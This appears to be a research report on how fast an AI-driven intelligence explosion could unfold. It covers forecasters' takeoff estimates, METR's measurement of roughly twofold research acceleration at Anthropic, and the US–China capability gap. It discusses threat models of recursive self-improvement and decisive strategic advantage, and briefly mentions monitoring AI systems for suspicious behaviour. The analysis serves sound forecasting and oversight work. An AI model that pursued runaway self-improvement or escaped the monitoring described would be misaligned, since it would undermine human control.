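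The AI Futures Project's simulations gave a 26 percent chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 percent in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, factories and the wider economy. In the AXRP interview, he gave a median of two years and about a one in five chance of more than ten. A four-month lead would be more than a third of the transition if it took under a year, but only one-thirtieth if it took ten years.

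Lifland's median forecast for the time between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at everything was 15 months, even though his median dates for the two were 2032 and 2035. Both dates have long tails of very late outcomes, so readers who subtract one of the group's published medians from another can easily get the wrong duration.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts twice in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A second-quarter update moved the dates slightly earlier still. *AI 2040*, the group's scenario describing what it thinks governments should do, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if they take no decisive action.

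The expected date has moved closer, but the expected takeoff has become a little slower. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, also suspects that real research contains sequential steps that no model includes, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts. But after seeing early results from a test of AI's research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast it improves, which makes a fast takeoff more likely.

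An early explosion might also be a faster one. In the December model, 35 percent of the simulations in which AI overtook human coders by 2027 were more aggressive than *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the same favourable parameter values speed up research before and after that point. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because if the crucial methods arrive late, companies will already have enormous amounts of compute and the explosion could be extremely fast.

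He has also changed his mind about concentration. He still expects events to roughly follow *AI 2027*, a year or two later, but he doesn't expect any one company to have as large a lead as the fictional company in that scenario.

### What other experts can add

Davidson and Houlden's five researchers answered a question about speed, but most larger surveys ask when AI will reach some level, not how quickly it would progress from there. The dates they collect are also hard to use. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. A machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through. Their answers also changed a lot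 depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that there is nothing close to a consensus to defer to. They note that people at the companies building AI tend to give earlier dates, with Anthropic and OpenAI naming years such as 2027 and 2028. Those people know more about the newest systems than academics do, but they also have more reason to believe their work is about to succeed.

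Expert forecasts also disagree. At one extreme, Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Both wrote before anyone could measure how fast language models improve. Forecasts based on recent data are slower, with typical durations of months to years and a substantial chance that the explosion fizzles out. No recent model produces a takeoff of a few days when its parameters are set near the middle of their ranges.

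### How far the forecasts are independent

Forethought and the AI Futures Project agree on a good deal, but they have also drawn on each other's work. Davidson and Houlden took two of their methods for estimating the initial speed-up from the research for *AI 2027*. Lifland and Greenblatt reviewed their paper, and Kokotajlo helped with its comparison between AI and the brain. Forethought also cites Davidson and Houlden's figure for r in its estimates for the three loops. A mistake in the shared material, such as overestimating what AI labour can do without more chips, would affect several forecasts.

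The two groups' methods overlap less on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden rely on how much research effort it took to make AI training more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at how quickly AI has moved from below-average to expert human performance on various measures, and assumed that research taste will improve in a similar way. Because they used different data, their lower estimate of the chance of acceleration is more informative than any agreement on the initial speed-up. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures model gives a 38 percent chance of one at least as fast, although it measures from an earlier starting point and assumes that companies keep adding chips.

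Agreement between estimates from a single model is even weaker evidence. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project estimated the date of automated coding in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be more confident. The estimates use different data, but the same people chose the inputs and ran them through the same model of AI research. For one key input, the rate at which AI's help to programmers is growing, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. The group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

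All of these forecasts also leave out deliberate slowdowns. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the research, and since the second-quarter update the AI Futures forecasts describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts are therefore closer to estimates of the top speed than to predictions of what companies and governments will allow.

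So far, forecasts can be checked against events only for the years before full automation. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI progress has gone at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. This is good evidence that the scenario's early years were roughly right, but much weaker evidence about the explosion itself. Kokotajlo also trusts the model less on the explosion than on dates. When he published the December version, he didn't expect the following year to bring much evidence about takeoff speeds, and he thought disputes over how to model a takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

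## Measurements of AI-driven research speed inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to measure how close they are to full automation, the point where most of the forecasts start. They publish figures on the share of research that AI does and on the speed at which AI improves, and the two are easy to confuse. At Anthropic, which has released the most data, AI now writes most of the code. An outside assessment in November 2026 found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figures for code are fairly clear, but the estimate of speed depends on which models and tests it includes.

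Nearly all of these figures come from the companies. Even the outside assessment relied on data supplied by Anthropic, which removed much of that evidence from the public version.

### How much of the research AI does

Between January 2025 and May 2026, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent to over 80 percent, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The typical engineer was also producing about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic admits in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

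Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

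Research involves much more than code, so Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and overly generous ratings would inflate the share. The 26 percent is also not a share of working time, so it doesn't measure how many hours of human work Claude has replaced.

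OpenAI and Google have given vaguer accounts. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying it uses it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Either statement could be true whether AI was doing 5 percent of the research or 50 percent.

OpenAI rates its models for AI self-improvement, one of the risks it tracks before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three new models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but none reached High for self-improvement. Chan and colleagues add that the later GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI repeated its goal of building an automated AI researcher,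 and its target date is March 2028.

AI has shown early signs of progress beyond coding. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that it can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this kind of research taste to matter most once AI does all the coding. An automated system has also generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. These individual successes don't show how often AI would choose well if it ran a company's whole research programme.

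### Why a large share of the work can bring a small gain in speed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If a task takes up a fraction f of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If tasks that take up 26 percent of the working time at an AI company became instant, the company's work would go only about 1.35 times faster, because the other 74 percent would take as long as before. A tenfold speedup would require eliminating 90 percent of the time.

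By the same rule, engineers could produce eight times as much code without making research anywhere near eight times faster. If they used to spend 30 percent of their time writing code, doing that part eight times faster would make their work as a whole only about 1.36 times faster. They would still have to decide what to build, wait for experiments and check the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now generates so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

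Amdahl's law assumes that the company does the same work faster. When labour becomes cheap, a company will probably also do work it would once have skipped, such as extra tests or minor experiments. This would raise AI's share of the work without speeding up any existing project. However, the calculation with 26 percent leaves out the help AI gives people with the other 74 percent. If that help made people 26 percent faster, the overall speed-up would be about 1.7x instead of 1.35x.

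Staff surveys haven't settled how large the gain is. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for an older model, Claude Mythos 5. METR, which measures AI's time horizon, considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

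*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain is very unlikely to be literally true. If it were, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI help in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking.

Even if a twelvefold gain in productivity were real, it would speed up AI progress by much less than twelve times. In Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, the speed of software progress is roughly proportional to the square root of researchers' thinking speed, so staff working 12 times as fast would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast. If software previously supplied half of all progress, and compute kept growing as before, total progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. This is close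 to METR's estimate from test scores, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

### How much faster the models are improving

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety plans, has a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one of the two ways to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to full automation of AI R&D. In November, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to do this.

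A doubling of the pace of progress can also meet the threshold, so that one year brings what would normally take two. The baselines are the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect without AI's help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. The square-root calculation shows that a company could double its staff's productivity and still fall well short of doubling its progress.

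According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced its 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

METR read the full version of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

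METR also published a much larger study on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing. The team also reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was a factor of about two, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

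METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR thought that a wave of hiring, a large body of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

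Davidson and Houlden assume that compute and software each supply half of AI progress. If that was true of Anthropic before the speed-up, and its compute kept growing at the old rate, a 1.9x overall speed-up means that software progress became about 2.8 times as fast. Counting only the part METR attributes to AI gives about 2.4x. Davidson and Houlden's low estimate for the jump at full automation was 2x, which now looks too low. But they were measuring progress in effective compute, and a point on a test index may not correspond to a fixed amount of it.

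### How robust is the doubling?

METR's estimate changes a lot with the method. Lorica reports a range of 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the tests, and 1.4x when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic had also published lower figures for its own models, which thezvi cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

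The last column of the table shows what these figures could mean for a leader whose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, if a follower four months behind learns nothing from the leader.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace | Gap from a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1x | 2.2x |
| METR, lowest result from different analyses | 1.1x | 2.3x |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4x | 2.9x |
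| Anthropic, for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7x | 3.7x |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9x | 4.3x |
| METR, highest result from different analyses | 2.9x | 9.3x |

Even the highest estimate gives a gap of less than one order of magnitude, which a rival could still offset with more chips.

Public models show less sign of acceleration than Anthropic's internal data. On Epoch AI's index, the best score among public models grew by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no obvious change of pace. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived. The acceleration is much easier to see after including three stronger models that Anthropic finished training between July and October without releasing them.

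Anthropic's pace could also differ from the overall frontier's if Anthropic was catching up to its rivals. A company that starts behind can progress twice as fast as before while the best score in the industry rises at a constant rate, and some of its progress might come from ideas it learned from rivals. The drop to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although it could also mean that the other companies sped up less.

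The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace was a quarter below normal, a 1.9x acceleration would be only about 1.4x the normal pace. The tests also consist largely of well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, and models may be improving more slowly at the messier work of running a research programme.

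Outsiders can't resolve these questions because most of the best evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff but has some ties to the industry. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

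Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. If he is right, the redactions also help Anthropic keep its gains to itself. A leading developer with a valuable method for automating research would have good reason to hide the best evidence that the method works.

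### One step up, or continuing acceleration?

A doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that an intelligence explosion has begun. METR's 1.9x figure compares the periods before and after October 2025, and it would be about the same whether the speed jumped once and then stayed constant or rose gradually throughout the year.

If Anthropic stayed at twice the normal pace, it would make two years of normal progress in the next year, and a four-month lead would be worth about 4.6x throughout. If its speed instead doubled every four months, it would make almost five years of normal progress, and the same lead would be worth about 460x by the end of the year.

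METR found some signs of continuing acceleration. It thought AI's contribution had grown over time, and it saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A company that still depends on human researchers for those contributions is some way from the loop that Good described.

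The acceleration still surprised people who study the subject. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Thezvi also considers a twofold speed-up in October 2026 several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule, although the AI Futures Project had earlier judged progress to be somewhat slower than in that scenario.

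Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her extrapolation assumes that research speed will keep rising, which METR's comparison of two periods can't establish.

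Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index, which would double productivity in about five points. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent, which would double it in about eight. Anthropic's staff said that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If those models were less than five points apart, the answers would imply that the company had passed the threshold. But the answers come from the same informal polls that METR distrusts, and individual productivity isn't the same as the productivity of the whole company. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR published its study, judged that gains from newer systems were probably getting close to the threshold but hadn't reached it.

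### A threshold met in advance

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a doubling. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

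Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But the declaration is a forecast by people with access to secret data, and it adds little to METR's measurement for anyone who can't see the forecasts behind it. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

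There is good reason to decide early, because faster progress appears in test scores only after the research that caused it is finished. A company that waited for a clear trend might be well into the acceleration before it took precautions. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. These measures could also make its methods harder to steal, which would help preserve any lead it has.

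A claim of rapid progress may encourage investors to buy shares, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks. It is hard to tell how much each influenced the wording. The change of position at least fits the earlier evidence, because METR had already estimated the acceleration at close to twofold in both of its November publications.

### Comparing one company with another

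A decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast the leader moves relative to its rivals, but METR studied only Anthropic. If every leading company had doubled its pace, their leads in months would be unchanged, but if only Anthropic had, it would be extending its lead or catching up. No comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google has shown which case is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. The company says it has published its own scores over time to help establish a common measure of progress.

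However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts two serious problems with this measure: the scores are hard to compare between companies, and they miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because they come from the company's internal code. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one was much better at research, the difference that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

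Release dates are a poor substitute for measurements of internal research speed because companies sometimes delay their models deliberately. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A six-week training delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead if rivals kept going, but delaying only a release would not slow the leader's internal research. Someone judging the race by public models could therefore think a company had fallen behind when it was holding back its best system.

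## Observations of how concentrated AI capability is

Judging roughly by public test scores, two American companies were almost level in mid-2026, and most of their main rivals, including the best Chinese developers, were five to eight months behind. China stays this close with about a sixteenth of America's computing power, partly by learning from American models. It might lose that help during an intelligence explosion, so a close race today is weak evidence that the race would stay close.

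### Who is in front

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

A company can keep the lead when one of its models replaces another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only clear improvements would make several leads moderately longer.

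The table gives the June scores of one strong model from each of seven companies. The last column is based on the assumption that the top score rises by 14 points a year, as it has recently.

| Model | Company | Score | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 | about a week |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 155.1 | 5 months |
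| Muse Spark | Meta | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba (China) | 153.2 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | 148.9 | 11 months |

The index can't reliably measure a difference of a week, so OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied. Google and Meta were closer to Alibaba than to OpenAI or Anthropic. On these scores, America's lead over China came from the top two companies, which have both released stronger models since.

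### How far behind the followers are

Most Chinese developers publish their best systems as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers therefore often use open models as a stand-in for Chinese AI, though the two groups aren't identical. Alibaba has kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, for example, and Google and OpenAI have published some open models.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the world's leading model on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. This method favors open models, which count as having caught up if they beat the earlier leader in just 5 percent of statistical resamples. If they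 had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The table also includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

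| Models | Tests | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models, early 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | about 6 months |
| Open models | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |

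DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag is two months or eight, depending on who chose the tests. On one mathematics contest, it scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so private ones are better evidence. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the post also warns that private tests of Chinese models often rely on outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly and make the gap look too large.

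AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it only got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

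A single ranking can mislead, as it did with the next Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it in July, and it ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, given 41 known software flaws, never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models succeeded with 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

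Arena scores can be close even when models differ a lot on hard tasks, because most people don't ask questions that would reveal the difference. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena in March. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. The lead was 39 points, which under the usual Elo formula means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

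### Chips and money

The inputs to AI are much more concentrated than its capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion. The five American companies would each spend, on average, about 50 percent more than the four Chinese companies combined. By some estimates, Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, at 80 percent a year against 76 percent, but at those rates the ratio of American to Chinese spending would take about 30 years to halve.

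American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which probably explains part of the difference in compute. The gap in spending is about 7.5-fold while the gap in compute is 16-fold, as we would expect if Chinese companies got fewer good chips for their money. But one year's spending isn't directly comparable with chips bought over several years, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the controls. Companies may also get around the controls. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in other countries, such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded.

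Export controls may matter more over time. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. He attributed this to export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and a crackdown on training with American models' outputs.

National totals are a poor guide to how much compute any single project could use. If five American projects had equal shares of the country's compute, each would have about three times as much as all of China. A government that pooled its companies' chips would create a much stronger project than any that exists now, concentrating AI capability further without any new invention.

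### How the followers keep up

China's lag is shorter than you would expect from its shortage of compute. Forethought estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these make effective compute grow 13.5-fold a year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should therefore take about 13 months to reach the leader's current level.

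Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also arrived at an expected lead of about 13 months, but put the actual lead at around 6.5 months. Halving the lead has the same effect as cutting America's compute advantage from 16x to 4x. The think tank attributes the shorter lead to distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets examples of good reasoning without having to discover how to produce them.

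The calculation compares the expected lag with the observed one, though, so the difference includes anything that helps China catch up, not only distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can copy efficiency improvements that American companies have already proved, and buy the same specialised data and training exercises at lower prices. They can also read American researchers' blog posts and hear gossip from parties in San Francisco. Spies may steal methods or the models themselves.

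Ideas also spread through staff. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number of them stay there to work. A researcher who returns from an American company knows which approaches failed there. Companies rarely publish this information, and it could save a rival months of experiments.

Stealing a finished model would shorten the lag much more than any of these, because the thief wouldn't have to train anything. The steady lag of several months is weak evidence that Chinese companies haven't been releasing stolen copies of the best American models. We can't tell from the lag whether a government is secretly using a stolen model, since it would have good reason to hide the theft.

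Imitation also makes existing capabilities cheaper to use. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek's model cost an average of $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference in the price of using the models, not the cost of developing them. CAISI found that one of OpenAI's small models cost about as much to run as DeepSeek's, so much of the saving comes from general progress in making models cheaper.

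Better algorithms alone help a follower catch up only slowly. If they cut the compute required for training threefold a year, then after 6.5 months a follower still needs more than half of what the leader used. Making up a 16-fold compute disadvantage this way would take two and a half years. China has caught up faster because its own compute is growing and it copies so much.

### What stays inside the companies

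Public comparisons of AI capability omit what companies have not released. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and selected partners were already using it to fix bugs before its public release. The effects were visible to outsiders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

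OpenAI has restricted its best systems too. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to give the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, Axios reported. In October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Outsiders could not test what else the model could do.

Unreleased models distort the measured lead when companies wait different lengths of time before release. If every company released its models three months after finishing them, public scores would give the right lead. But if the leader waited six months and the follower one, the true lead would be five months longer than the public one. American companies have lately had strong reasons to wait, because their newest models are dangerous. Chinese companies that publish their models have less to gain by holding them back.

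Restrictions can also reverse the ranking for ordinary users. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards turned off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A customer who wants help with hacking might therefore get more from the weaker Chinese model, even though the American company and a few chosen partners have a far better one.

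### When a leader pauses

If a company pauses while its rivals carry on, its lead shrinks by a month for every month of the pause. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause covered training as well as the use of its most capable models with tools, so it presumably took away some of the AI help that OpenAI's researchers rely on. The typical leading model stays on top for seven weeks, so even a short pause can make a company lose first place.

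Companies often give competition with China as the reason they can't slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, none had a clear answer.

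ChinaTalk argues that the effect of a slowdown on the American lead depends on what slows down. If American companies continued their research but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. If they stayed 6.5 months behind the public models, they would be about 12.5 months behind the models inside American companies, almost double the public gap.

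At the growth rate of 13.5-fold a year, a company that gave up half its compute would be set back by a little over three months. That would leave the United States with about half of its present lead. This fits ChinaTalk's judgement that such limits would use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it.

A complete halt would be much riskier. Chinese developers could keep learning from already public models until they caught up with them, so a six-month halt might use up nearly the whole lead. They might catch up more slowly, though, because developers gain less from copying a model as they approach its level.

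### Would a close race stay close?

No company has so far made a discovery that kept everyone else more than about a year behind, which is a reason to doubt that one brilliant idea would give its owner lasting control. But this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, moved between companies and published many of their results, and when the leading companies sold access to nearly everything they built.

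During an intelligence explosion, the leader might not sell access to its models, because it could earn more by using its chips for research and because each model would be out of date before it was ready for public launch. Followers would then be unable to distill the leader's models. By the Institute for Progress's figures, losing distillation alone would double China's lag to 13 months, even if AI progressed no faster than it does today.

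A shortage of compute would also set a follower back more in an intelligence explosion than it does now. At present, it mainly limits the size of the model a follower can train. In an explosion, it would also limit the number of AI researchers it could run. With λ at 0.5 in the standard growth model, a project with a sixteenth of its rival's chips would take four years to make the progress its rival makes in one.

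In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were only about a week apart. Even at ten times the normal speed of progress, a week's lead is a gap of only about 1.6x. At the same speed, China's 6.5-month lag would be a gap of more than 100,000x, if software had that much room to improve. These figures are compatible with an intelligence explosion that leaves the two American companies far ahead of everyone else, with neither dominating the other.

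Small differences between the two companies could still grow. If one automated its research seven weeks before the other, the gap would be about 22x with progress at ten times the normal speed, and more if progress kept accelerating. The leading company has changed several times in the past few years, so luck might partly determine which one is ahead when the explosion begins.

### Who gains from each feedback loop

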